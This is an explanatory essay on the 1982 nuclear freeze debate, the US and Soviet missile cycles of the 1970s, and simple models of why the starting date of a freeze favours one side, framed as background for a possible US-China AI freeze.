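# Out-of-step weapons cycles and the objection that a freeze locks in an advantage: the 1982 nuclear freeze and a US-Chinese AI freeze

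## What was the objection that a nuclear freeze would lock in an advantage?

The nuclear freeze was an early 1980s proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. Each would keep its forces at their level on an agreed date while the two countries negotiated reductions. Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote the founding text in 1980. A mass campaign grew around it, and in March 1982 the campaign's allies in Congress introduced a freeze resolution.

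Opponents of the freeze, most prominently President Ronald Reagan, doubted that anyone could verify it. They also raised what is now known as the lock-in objection, that a freeze makes permanent whatever advantage one side holds on the day it starts. This objection applies even if both sides keep their word. The Soviet Union had recently fielded a new generation of land-based missiles, while the United States was still working on its next generation of weapons, including the MX (a large land-based missile), the Trident II or D5 (a submarine missile) and the B-1 bomber. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet generation in place and cancelled the American one. The same question arises for any two rivals considering a halt partway through a competition, including the United States and China in the development of AI.

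### The weapons

Each superpower could strike the other's homeland in three ways. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were based on land, most of them in hardened underground shafts called silos. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) were carried at sea, where they were very hard for an enemy to find. Heavy bombers carried bombs or cruise missiles and took hours to arrive, compared with roughly half an hour for an ICBM. Americans called their own combination the triad and expected that no single attack could destroy all of it.

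A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) missile carries several warheads, each with its own target. Cameron (2025) defines counterforce weapons as those that can destroy the other side's nuclear forces. The combination worried planners because it gives an advantage to whoever fires first. If a missile carries ten warheads and the attacker assigns two to each silo, one missile can in principle destroy five silos, provided the warheads are accurate enough.

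### What the freeze would have stopped and allowed

Forsberg wanted a proposal that ordinary people could take up. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral", she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. The details were less simple. *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter in a 1985 National Academies study of arms control, notes that no single authoritative text ever settled them. The fullest versions are Forsberg's 1980 memorandum, *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, and her article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, which appeared in Scientific American in November 1982.

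Under her proposal, both countries would stop making uranium-235 and plutonium for weapons, testing nuclear weapons, and fabricating and assembling warheads. They would also stop testing, producing and deploying missiles for nuclear delivery, and they could not add nuclear bombers of new or existing types.

Under the proposed freeze, a country could still repair an aging missile or bomber with new parts and, if it was past repair, replace it with another of the same type. Supporters thought this could go on for decades. They expected the last B-52 bombers, which the US Air Force had received in 1960–62, to serve through the 1990s if spare parts held out, and they argued that technicians could keep missiles working by replacing worn guidance units and computers. Warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of 12 years, so each side could run enough reactor capacity, under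 safeguards, to maintain its existing stock. The freeze did not cover submarines themselves, but a navy could build a new one only to replace one it retired, and only to carry existing missiles.

The freeze also left out non-nuclear air defences and anti-submarine weapons. Critics objected that the Soviet Union could go on improving the defences that American bombers had to get past while the bombers stayed as they were. The version of the freeze that the House of Representatives passed in May 1983 included these weapons, which would have made a treaty harder to negotiate and verify.

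Forsberg did not intend the halt to be permanent. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Hearings* (1982), she spoke of "five or ten years during which reductions would be negotiated". This weakens the objection that a freeze would make an advantage permanent, but only if the reductions happen. Critics replied that the Soviet Union would have little reason to agree to reductions once it was satisfied with the frozen levels.

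The rule on replacement matters more to the lock-in objection than any other part of the scheme. The rule is the same for both sides, but its effect depends on what each has already fielded. The Soviet Union could replace a worn-out missile of its newest type with an identical one, while the United States could replace a worn-out Minuteman only with another Minuteman, not with the MX, the ICBM meant to succeed it.

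Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a much shorter text on 10 March 1982. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze". The freeze would end the testing, production and further deployment of warheads and of the missiles and other systems that carry them, and major reductions would follow. The campaign wanted an immediate freeze, but the senators' wording left the date to the negotiators. The lock-in objection is largely about when a freeze should begin.

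### Reagan's answer

At a news conference on 31 March 1982, a reporter asked Reagan why he did not seek a freeze now and reductions later (Reagan Library, 1982). Reagan replied that the Soviet Union had, on balance, "a definite margin of superiority", enough to create what he called a "window of vulnerability". A freeze would therefore be "disadvantageous" and even dangerous, he said, and would remove any Soviet incentive to reduce. He pointed to the Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which he said Moscow had shown no interest in discussing until America's allies asked for missiles of their own.

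Specialists used "window" in a more specific sense. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the usual version, in which Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs might destroy the American ICBMs in a first strike and leave enough Soviet weapons in reserve to deter retaliation. Reagan gave a different account that evening, in which the Soviet Union could absorb American retaliation and then strike again. Even some people who believed in the window criticized his account.

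He preferred a rival resolution by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, who wanted a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to equal and much lower levels. According to Lowenthal and Freedman, those who wanted to freeze at once saw rough parity, while those who wanted reductions first saw a Soviet lead that had to be corrected.

### Level and timing

Opponents of the freeze usually made two independent claims without distinguishing them. The level claim was that the United States was behind in 1982. The timing claim was that the Soviet Union had just finished a generation of weapons while the American one was still to come, so a freeze then would cancel only the American one.

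Richard Burt, who directed politico-military affairs at the State Department, objected on grounds of both level and timing in an interview that appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*. He said a freeze would lock the United States into military disadvantages, and one of his examples was that the Soviet Union had developed "a new generation of intercontinental ballistic missiles" with no American equivalent. The lack of an equivalent is a matter of level, while the newness of the missiles and the fact that an American reply was on the way are matters of timing.

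Reagan made the level claim on its own in a radio address of 17 April 1982, saying that a freeze "would be fine if we were equal in strategic capability" (Reagan Library 1982). Taken literally, this means he would not object to a freeze between equals.

Whether the two were equal depended on what one counted. Jeffrey Barlow, in the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), assembled these figures to show that they were not:

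| Measure | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,052 | 1,398 |
| SLBM launchers | 520 | 989 |
| Strategic bombers, medium-range included | 376 | 835 |
| Missile throw-weight (the payload the missiles can lift), million pounds | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| Warheads, approximate | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| Equivalent megatons (destructive power against cities and industry) | 2,107 | 8,440 |

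Five of the six rows favour the Soviet Union. The bomber row favours it only because Barlow included medium-range aircraft. Freeze supporters counted only intercontinental bombers and found the United States well ahead. The throw-weight and megatonnage rows reflect the Soviet preference for very large missiles. Lowenthal and Freedman thought the two forces were built too differently to compare directly, and said the United States led in warheads and ICBM accuracy.

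The timing claim depends on the difference between a country's stock (the weapons it has fielded) and its pipeline (those it is developing or building), not on these totals. A freeze keeps the stock but ends work on the pipeline, so it takes more from the country that has not yet fielded its new generation of weapons. Critics of the freeze pointed out that in the previous ten years the Soviet Union had deployed three new ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, while the United States had deployed none. Barlow counted three new or significantly upgraded American strategic missiles since 1971 and at least nineteen Soviet ones. The Soviet count is high because he listed each variant separately, including four versions of the SS-18. Grouped by basic type, the nineteen come to ten, still far more than the American three.

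Reagan made the timing claim himself in his speech of 8 March 1983, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. He said a freeze would prevent the "long overdue modernization" of American and allied defences and leave "our aging forces increasingly vulnerable". Robert Dean, Burt's deputy, had said more bluntly at the Federation of American Scientists' hearings that the Minuteman force was getting old and would have to be replaced at some point, and that the replacement was the MX. Someone could accept that argument and still believe that the two sides were level in 1982.

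Suppose two countries have forces of equal worth, 100 each on a scale that both accept. Country A finished replacing its weapons last year and plans nothing more for a decade. Country B has older weapons and will bring in new ones over the next three years, raising its force to 120. If they freeze today, both stay at 100. A loses nothing it had planned, while B loses the planned increase of 20 and must keep its older weapons. The level claim, that one side is ahead, is therefore false here, but the timing claim, that a freeze now would hurt one side more, is true. The reverse can also happen. A country that is behind does better with a freeze if its rival has more new weapons on the way, because the gap stops growing.

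It is less clear how much B has to complain of. B has lost 20 points compared with the future it expected but nothing compared with the day of the freeze, so A could fairly say that the agreement has denied B a lead instead of locking one in for A. B can still object that its weapons are older. Lowenthal and Freedman made this point about the real case, noting that the Soviet force had been "modernized more recently", which could matter in a freeze because the American systems would be more exposed to the uncertainties of aging. Supporters of the freeze answered by pointing to the replacement rule and the long-lived B-52. The timing claim is therefore strongest where like-for-like repair cannot keep old weapons reliable, or where the side with the newer weapons already has a real lead.

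### The supporters' starting point

Freeze supporters started from the premise that the two countries were at parity. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg's *Call* stressed that a freeze would retain the existing balance and open the way to deep reductions. Supporters granted that the Soviet Union had more strategic missiles and larger ICBMs, but pointed out that the United States led in total warheads, intercontinental bombers and small, accurate cruise missiles. Hatfield added that 70 to 75 per cent of the Soviet arsenal was based on land, where it was easier to attack, compared with about 25 per cent of American missiles. Supporters also argued that such comparisons meant little when each country could destroy the other's cities many times over.

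Forsberg replied to Reagan in the Texas Observer (1982) that both forces were partly vulnerable but neither side could threaten a disarming first strike. "This is a stable balance," she said. The Observer also cited the Defense Department's report for fiscal 1982, which rated the two countries "roughly equal in strategic nuclear power". The Observer attributed this judgment to Reagan's Pentagon, but Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, issued the report in January 1981, just before Reagan took office. The report is therefore weaker evidence against Reagan than the article suggested, though it does show that the official American estimate was parity shortly before it changed to inferiority.

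Supporters of the freeze agreed with their opponents about the facts of timing. Forsberg had pressed for a freeze in 1980 because a new generation of counterforce weapons was coming, which she expected to upset the balance and make war more likely in a crisis. Stopping the MX and the Trident II was part of the purpose. The campaign's leaders also disputed that the Soviet Union would stand still while the United States built its new weapons. They said the American programme would give Moscow "an incentive to go forward with their own new generation of weapons systems", and that any American gain would last only until the new Soviet weapons arrived.

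## How did American and Soviet missile programmes come to be out of step by 1982?

The United States began putting MIRVs on its land-based missiles in 1970, finished in 1975, and fielded no new type of ICBM for the rest of the decade. The Soviet Union began in 1974, and when the freeze debate opened in 1982 it was still replacing its first MIRVed missiles with improved ones. Meanwhile, the next planned American weapons, the MX and the B-1, had met opposition at home.

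### The American generation of the 1970s

The Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM, first went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. By April 1967 the US Air Force had 1,000 of them, according to Norris and Cochran's *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997). The total then stayed at 1,000 while the Air Force changed the missiles inside the silos. *Minuteman Turns 40* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) describes a nine-year programme that replaced every Minuteman I with one of two successors. The Minuteman II had a longer range and better guidance but still carried one warhead, while the Minuteman III could carry three independently targetable warheads (MIRVs).

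The first Minuteman IIIs went on alert in North Dakota on 19 August 1970. By July 1975 the Minuteman force consisted of 450 IIs and 550 IIIs. Together with 54 older Titan II missiles, they carried about 2,200 warheads.

The Navy was changing its missiles at the same time. In March 1971 it sent the first submarine to sea with Poseidon, a missile with up to ten small warheads, and it eventually put Poseidon on 31 submarines. From October 1979 it refitted twelve of these with Trident I, which carried up to eight warheads, each about twice as powerful as Poseidon's. USS Ohio, the first of a new class of submarine, deployed with Trident I on 1 October 1982. The bomber force was changing too. Norris and Cochran estimate that its load included 192 air-launched cruise missiles at the end of 1982, up from none a year earlier.

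The complaint that the United States had stood still was therefore only partly true even of ICBMs. Between December 1979 and February 1983 the Air Force fitted 300 of its 550 Minuteman IIIs with a new 335-kiloton warhead in place of the 170-kiloton one, though the missile itself was still the one introduced in 1970. The total number of American strategic warheads had stopped growing, while the Soviet total had not. The Defense Department's annual reports put the American total at 9,200 at the start of 1979 and 9,000 two years later, while the Soviet total rose from 5,000 to 7,000.

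### The Soviet generation

In the late 1960s Soviet military, industrial and political leaders began a long argument, known as the "small civil war", over what their missiles were for. Most of the ICBMs the Soviet Union had built that decade were in weakly protected silos, so they were of little use unless it fired first. The alternative was to build missiles that could survive an attack and then retaliate. The leaders settled on MIRVed missiles in hardened silos, as Podvig (2008) reconstructed in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

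The Soviet Union approved three multiple-warhead missiles at once: the SS-17 with four warheads, the SS-19 with six and the SS-18 with eight. Podvig attributes the choice largely to wanting to satisfy the design bureaus and hold down the cost of converting silos. The SS-17 and SS-18 went into rebuilt silos of older missiles, while the SS-19 needed new ones. Development began in 1969 and 1970, and the first SS-18s entered service in 1974.

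Work on improved versions of all three started in 1976, only two years later. Flight tests followed in October 1977 and deployment in 1979. The engineers left the rockets almost unchanged and concentrated on the guidance system and the upper stage that releases the warheads one by one. They also raised the SS-18's load from eight warheads to ten. Technicians could upgrade some missiles entirely in their silos by replacing the top section.

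The table shows Soviet deployments alongside the main American events. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the number of missiles of the original version and the second is the number of improved ones.

| Year | United States | SS-17 | SS-18 | SS-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | First Minuteman III on alert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1971 | First Poseidon submarine deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1972–73 | Minuteman III deployment continues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
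| 1974 | Minuteman III deployment continues | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1975 | Minuteman III force reaches 550 | 10 | 16 | 60 |
| 1976 | No new strategic missile | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| 1977 | Carter cancels B-1 production | 80 | 134 | 140 |
| 1978 | Factory delivers last Minuteman III | 110 | 176 | 170 |
| 1979 | Trident I at sea; new Minuteman III warhead | 120 | 188 + 60 | 190 + 20 |
| 1980 | Congress disputes MX basing and Trident II funds | 120 + 30 | 188 + 120 | 190 + 110 |
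| 1981 | Reagan revives the B-1 | 80 + 70 | 136 + 172 | 190 + 110 |
| 1982 | Cruise missiles on bombers; USS Ohio deploys | 40 + 110 | 82 + 226 | 190 + 140 |

The Soviet figures come from Podvig, but the SS-17 figures for 1980 to 1982 are partly reconstructed. His table has no entries for the improved SS-17 before 1984, and its yearly totals fall short by 30 missiles in 1980, 70 in 1981 and 110 in 1982. Adding those missiles brings the SS-17 force to 150 in each year, the full deployment that Norris and Cochran give. The SS-18 column includes up to 30 missiles that carried a single very large warhead.

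### How far "just completed" was true

By 1982 the Soviet Union had deployed almost all the missiles in its programme. The three types together numbered 758 in 1980 and 788 in 1982, and levelled off at 818. The number of warheads also matched Soviet plans. Podvig reports that the plans from the "small civil war" called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s, and multiplying his 1982 missile numbers by the warheads each type carried gives about 6,300.

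Improved versions make up 476 of the 788 missiles in the 1982 column, about three-fifths, and 748 a year later. That increase of 272 is the largest in any year of the programme. Much of it came from the SS-19, of which 190 were still the original version in 1982 and none in 1983. So in 1982 the Soviet Union had finished adding MIRVed missiles but was still upgrading them.

The dates in Podvig's deployment table may be off by a year. His separate count of silos for 1979 lists 120 improved SS-18s and 110 improved SS-19s, the same numbers the table gives for 1980. If the table describes the start of each year, its 1983 column shows the position at the end of 1982, when the upgrade was nearly complete. The uncertainty matters less for the politics, because on either reading the upgrade was between half and two-thirds done when Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution in March 1982.

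In 1982, 610 of the Soviet Union's 1,398 ICBM silos still held older missiles, mostly variants of the SS-11, a small missile from the 1960s. A hundred of these older missiles had no warheads. Opponents of the freeze were right that the Soviet Union had recently deployed a large new generation of ICBMs, but "just completed" describes the number of missiles better than their technology.

### Why the American successors were late

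Carter cancelled production of the B-1 on 30 June 1977. The Michigan Daily's *Carter halts B-1 production* (1977) lists his reasons as faith in the cruise missile, a belief that the B-52 still had a role, and the B-1's cost. The Air Force had planned on 244 aircraft, each priced at more than $100 million. According to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*, no president had ever cancelled such a large weapon system so close to production.

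The Soviet news agency Tass complained that cancelling the B-1 made arms limitation harder, since Carter was shifting American reliance to cruise missiles, which worried the Soviet government more. Testing of the bomber continued, and Congress tried to reverse the decision even though Carter's own party controlled it. On 2 October 1981, a little over four years after the cancellation, Reagan ordered the construction of about 100 B-1s "as soon as possible", along with work on a stealth bomber for the 1990s (Reagan Library, 1981).

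The question of where to put the MX delayed it. American planners wanted a ten-warhead missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, but they also feared the "window of vulnerability", and a new missile in an old silo would have been an attractive target. The Carter administration planned to move each of 200 missiles among 23 shelters, 4,600 in all, so that Soviet reconnaissance could not tell which shelters held missiles. Aiming one warhead at each shelter would have used nearly all the warheads that Soviet MIRVed ICBMs carried in 1980.

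The plan was expensive and needed a lot of land. Peter Pry writes in a 2010 history of Congress's role, written for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that Congress would not let Carter deploy the missile until he had a basing scheme it accepted as survivable. Members doubted that the shelters were feasible or affordable, and some thought the missile itself would make a crisis more dangerous. In February 1981 Reagan's new defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said that any reasonably competent attorney could "snarl up" the shelters with environmental lawsuits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous Decade* (1981) reports that he was considering alternatives, including putting the MX on old surface ships.

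Reagan then cut the request to 100 missiles and proposed to place them in existing Minuteman silos until a better option was found. This was quicker, but it gave up the protection that had justified the shelters. Congress also rejected a later plan to build the silos close together. At the end of 1982 there was still no agreement on where to base the MX, and the first ten missiles did not become operational until December 1986.

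Trident II met less opposition, although it too nearly lost its funding. In 1980 the House Armed Services Committee removed all the money for the missile, but its Senate counterpart restored the full $97 million. Many members of Congress who disliked the MX came to support Trident II because it would be similarly accurate but carried on submarines, which were hard to find and so would not tempt an enemy to strike first. The missile was still in development in 1982.

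Pry mainly argues that Reagan's offensive programme was largely Carter's. The MX, Trident II and the cruise missiles all predated Reagan, and the B-1 was the only real difference between the two men's plans. This matters for the lock-in objection because the American programmes under way in 1982 were already several years old and had been held up by money and politics.

### Explaining the gap

Many American officials blamed the mismatch on their own country's restraint. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), a study from a research institute that favours strong nuclear forces, quotes Harold Brown's 1979 summary for Congress: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The study describes the Reagan programme as little more than the overdue replacement of American weapons developed in the 1950s and deployed in the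 1960s.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*, the United States decided in the 1960s to accept parity and cut its planned Minuteman force by half. But it then put MIRVs on more than half of the Minutemen it built, four years before the Soviet Union fielded any. In 1975 the United States had 550 MIRVed ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 86.

Restraint is an even weaker explanation for the delays of the later 1970s. Asked whether the B-1 decision was a gesture to Moscow, Carter said he would have gone ahead with the aircraft if he had been looking for a bargaining chip. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* reports his explanation that he had sought the best defence within a given budget. Carter also wanted the MX but could not get it through Congress. Brown's remark describes Soviet behaviour better than it explains why American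 weapons were late.

Design and procurement habits explain more of the difference in timing. The United States had built much of its force in a burst, so those weapons aged at the same time. Reagan told reporters in October 1981 that strategic arms had taken 20 per cent of the defence budget in the 1960s, "when we constructed many of the forces that exist today". American practice was not inherently slow, since the Air Force had introduced three versions of the Minuteman between 1962 and 1970, a pace comparable to the later Soviet one.

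The two countries differed more in how far they could upgrade their existing missiles. Soviet designers had made up for heavy warheads by building bigger rockets. When warheads shrank, the SS-18 had room for ten of them, and engineers could improve it by changing the top of the missile. The Minuteman III was small and had room for only three. To put ten warheads on one ICBM, the United States had to build a new missile, and by the late 1970s any new American ICBM also needed a new kind of base.

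The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements influenced the competition but did not set its timing. The 1972 agreement capped launchers but did not limit MIRVs, so both sides had reason to put more warheads on the launchers they already had. The United States had started doing this two years earlier, while the Soviet Union had not yet begun. The 1979 agreement barred any increase in the number of warheads on existing missiles. Before that, Soviet planners had considered versions of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and of the SS-19 with 18. Podvig counts the 1979 limit as a success for arms control, though he allows that the designers may have found such missiles impractical. In general, he thinks internal limits did more than treaties to restrain the size of the Soviet programme.

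Podvig attributes the Soviet build-up mainly to industrial inertia. The Soviet leadership approved a long programme around 1970, the design bureaus and factories carried it out, and the system had few means of stopping it. He concedes that Moscow also wanted at least parity and some political advantage, but gives these motives a limited role. Trachtenberg and his co-authors interpret the build-up as a drive for strategic superiority and the coercive power that would come with it.

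The evidence on numbers favours Podvig. In 1981 and 1982 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988, assuming that Moscow would ignore the 1979 limits. Soviet plans called for holding the total at 6,200 to 6,500 through the decade, and his deployment figures for 1988 total about 6,500. A government seeking superiority would have had little reason to stop at a figure it had fixed a decade earlier. Podvig's case on motives is less secure, since it relies heavily on the papers of one official inside the defence establishment, and a plan to hold numbers steady is compatible with steady improvement in quality. The schedule matters more than the motive for the timing of the two cycles. The Soviet programme kept to a plan from around 1970, while the American successors were delayed because Washington had not settled what to build and where to put it.

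## Why would the date of a freeze favour one side when cycles are out of step?

A small model with invented numbers shows how a mismatch between two countries' cycles affects a freeze. Each side's force has a single score for strength, and both sides accept the scoring. In 1982 even Americans could not agree among themselves on how to score the two forces.

### Alternating leads

Sides A and B each field a new generation of weapons every ten years, and each generation adds 10 units to the strength of the side that fields it. A reaches 10 units in year 0 and 20 in year 10. B has 5 units in year 0, then reaches 15 in year 5 and 25 in year 15.

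| Years | A's strength | B's strength | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 10 | 5 | A by 5 |
| 5 to 10 | 10 | 15 | B by 5 |
| 10 to 15 | 20 | 15 | A by 5 |
| 15 to 20 | 20 | 25 | B by 5 |

A leads by 5 in the first half of every decade and B leads by 5 in the second half. These leads cancel over a full decade, but on any particular date one side is ahead, even though the two sides have equally good weapons and field them equally often. A freeze on any date would therefore favour one of them.

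Now suppose the sides agree to a freeze that begins in year 6 and lasts D = 10 years, on terms like Forsberg's, which would have stopped testing and production as well as deployment. B fielded its new generation in year 5, and A still needs four years to finish its own. Without the freeze, B's lead would have lasted five years, from year 5 to year 10. With it, A resumes work in year 16 and finishes in year 20, so B's lead lasts D years longer.

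If a short freeze ran from year 6 to year 10 and covered only deployment, A would lose nothing, because it could keep developing its new generation and field it on schedule.

One way to add up leads of different lengths is in unit-years, where one unit-year is a lead of one unit for one year. During the ten-year freeze, B gains 50 unit-years (5 units for 10 years). Had the race continued, B would have led for four of those years, A for the next five and B for the last, for a net lead of zero unit-years. If the freeze had begun in year 1, A would have gained the 50 unit-years instead.

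The strategist Colin Gray, a critic of 1970s arms control, gave some support for the ten-year cycle. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), he put the lead time for a major strategic weapon at about ten years or longer, and concluded that neither superpower could time its programmes to answer the other's. The two schedules can therefore stay out of step for a long time without either government intending it.

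Gray, however, thought that the two countries built in different rhythms. The United States increased its effort after a shock, such as the invasion of South Korea in 1950 or of Afghanistan in 1979, and then coasted. The Soviet Union made small improvements year after year. To represent this, let B gain 1 unit every year while A still gains 10 at once. A is 5 ahead at the start of each decade, the sides are level in year 5, and A is almost 5 behind just before its next generation arrives.

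Each decade now has one neutral moment. The date still matters, but only because A builds in bursts. B's best date is the day before A's new weapons arrive, regardless of what B has done recently. The real Soviet programme was somewhere between these two versions, since Podvig's figures show its MIRVed missiles arriving in a wave over about eight years.

### A constant lag

In the second case, both sides go through the same generations in the same order, and the follower reaches each one L months after the leader. If the leader fields a new generation every G months, it is ahead by L/G generations on average. On any given date, the number of generations that only the leader has fielded is a whole number, so it equals L/G rounded down or up.

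If the follower's lag (L) is 18 months and the time between generations (G) is 12, L/G is 1.5. The leader fields new generations in months 0, 12, 24 and 36, and the follower matches the first three in months 18, 30 and 42. In month 25 the leader has fielded three generations and the follower one, a lead of two. By month 31 the follower has fielded its second, which cuts the lead to one. A freeze would preserve the gap that existed when it took effect, so the follower would much prefer a freeze in month 31, although it is behind in both months.

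If the follower's lag is shorter than the cycle, for example 6 months in a 12-month cycle, the leader alternates between being one generation ahead and being level. The follower can then hope for a freeze at parity, but it can never get one that leaves it ahead.

The date can change the lead by one generation at most, so its importance depends on how much a generation is worth. Suppose that the leader's technology improves by 12 units a year, however it divides that progress into generations, and that the lag stays at 18 months:

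| Months between generations (G) | Units per generation | L/G | Leader's advantage, depending on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 0.75 | 0 or 24 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.5 | 12 or 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 16 or 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

The average advantage is 18 units in every row, but as steps get smaller and more frequent, the date of a freeze goes from mattering a lot to mattering very little. Smaller steps also shrink alternating leads. If A and B each split their 10-unit generations into two of 5 units, five years apart, the lead still alternates between them but is only 2.5 units.

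Most real rivalries combine a steady gap with an alternating one. If A has an average advantage of m units over B and the cycles still last ten years, A's lead switches between m + 5 and m − 5. If m is 3, A is ahead by 8 for five years and behind by 2 for the next five, so the date of a freeze decides who leads. If m is 6, A's lead switches between 11 and 1, so A is ahead on every date. When the two cycles are exactly opposite, the date determines who leads only if the average gap is smaller than half a generation. For AI, whether the date decides who leads therefore depends on the measured values of L and G.

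### The best date for each side

Each side does best if the freeze starts after its own new generation has arrived and before its rival's has. With alternating leads, any date between year 0 and year 5 gives A the same 5-unit lead, but A still has reasons to want an early date. A proposal in year 0 leaves five years to negotiate before the advantage passes to B, while a proposal in year 4 leaves one. In year 0, A has also just finished a programme and spent little on the next, whereas by year 4 it would have to abandon work that was 40 per cent done.

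The model therefore predicts that a government will offer a freeze when its own cycle has just peaked and will object to the same offer five years later. Kissinger expressed a similar motive in May 1969 when, as national security adviser, he told President Richard Nixon that an agreement could freeze the strategic relationship in a way that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) quotes the memo as evidence that Kissinger wanted both stability and advantage. It also describes a school of thought that treats agreements as temporary tools for putting off competition until conditions improve. A memo about aims is weak evidence of how governments time their offers, which only the record of actual offers can show.

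If each side accepts a freeze only when it is ahead, they will never agree on a date, because they can't both be ahead at once. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the general idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. Both parties gain from cooperating, but each wants the best terms, and holding out for them can prevent an agreement.

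A longer freeze makes the dispute over the date worse. The difference between A's best date and its worst is 10 units for every year of the freeze, or 100 unit-years over ten years and 300 over thirty. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found a similar effect in a model where states bargain over a deal and then enforce it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier because a cheat has more to lose. But the terms also matter for longer, so states may bargain harder and delay agreement.

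### Comparing a freeze with the race

If someone proposes a ten-year freeze during B's half of the decade, the date favours B. Many opponents of the nuclear freeze went straight from a premise like this to the conclusion that the United States should refuse.

Accepting the offered freeze would leave A 50 unit-years behind. If A refuses, the race goes on, and neither side has a net lead over the ten years. A therefore loses 50 by accepting, before counting anything that the race costs. The loss looks like 100 if A compares the offer with a freeze on its own date, which would put it 50 ahead. But A cannot get that freeze by refusing this one, since B has the same reason to reject it.

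James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, made this point about another freeze. In November 2013 Iran and six powers reached an interim agreement that halted the progress of Iran's nuclear programme. Critics said the powers should have held out for Iran to dismantle its uranium enrichment completely. Acton (2013) replied that the relevant comparison was "between this deal and no deal".

Kissinger's staff defended the first SALT agreement in the same way. It capped missile launchers on both sides for five years and left the Soviet Union with more of them. Kissinger's office pointed out in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that the United States had no programme under way to add launchers, while Soviet yards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year. Without an agreement, the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles.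 The agreement allowed it 62 submarines and 950 missiles, against 41 and 656 for the United States. The notes were talking points for an agreement the administration wanted to sell, and the Soviet projection was the figure most favourable to its case, but it was still right to compare the agreement with what could have happened without it.

The agreement was also easier for the United States to accept than a full freeze would have been, because it did not restrict the American programme of putting MIRVs on missiles. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) recounts that Schelling complained in 1985 about such gaps, saying that negotiators had argued over numbers while accuracy, readiness and warheads per target went unregulated.

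A also has to forecast its own programme realistically. Suppose its next generation arrives five years late, in year 15 instead of year 10. Without a freeze, B then leads by 5 from year 5 to year 15, which is 50 unit-years. A ten-year freeze from year 5 would give B the same lead, so it would leave A no worse off over that decade. The MX was delayed in this way.

Nixon's Pentagon changed its position on a freeze as its forecast of congressional funding changed. According to Maurer, defence secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, at first wanted twelve missile defence sites. By late 1969 they doubted that Congress would pay for more than two, and they began to support a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. When the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites in 1970, they regretted the offer, and by 1971 the Defense Department was insisting on four American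 sites to one Soviet site.

### The costs and risks of going on

The race also costs money and creates dangers, which the unit-years leave out. Let v be the value that A puts on a lead of one unit for one year, c the yearly cost to A of continuing to build, and r the yearly cost to A of the dangers that the race adds for both sides. A freeze that starts on B's date and lasts one or more full decades costs A an average of 5v a year compared with the race, and it saves c + r. A should accept if

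c + r > 5v.

The length D does not appear, because the loss and the saving both grow with it. If v is 1, c is 2 and r is 2, the saving is 4 and the loss is 5, so A should refuse. If r is 4 instead, the saving is 6 and A should accept, although the date still favours B. B should accept in both cases, because it gains 5v as well as its own savings. A therefore cannot decide whether to accept a freeze just from knowing which side the date favours.

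Schelling and Morton Halperin based their theory of arms control on r. Their *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) calls the most important book on the subject, treats arms control as cooperation between potential enemies who share an interest in avoiding a war that starts by accident or in a panic. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization*, wanted forces that were "less in need of striking quickly" to avoid their own destruction.

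On this view, the sign of r depends on which weapons a freeze would keep. Much of the disagreement between Forsberg and Reagan about timing was about r. Forsberg's fear of the next counterforce weapons corresponds to a large, positive r, and Reagan's "window of vulnerability" corresponds to a negative one.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arming is puzzling because two states could negotiate the result that an arms race would produce and save the money they would have spent on arms. The savings form a surplus that the two states can divide. Coe and Vaynman compare every deal with a "no-deal" outcome in which one state arms and the other may respond by arming or going to war. They show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

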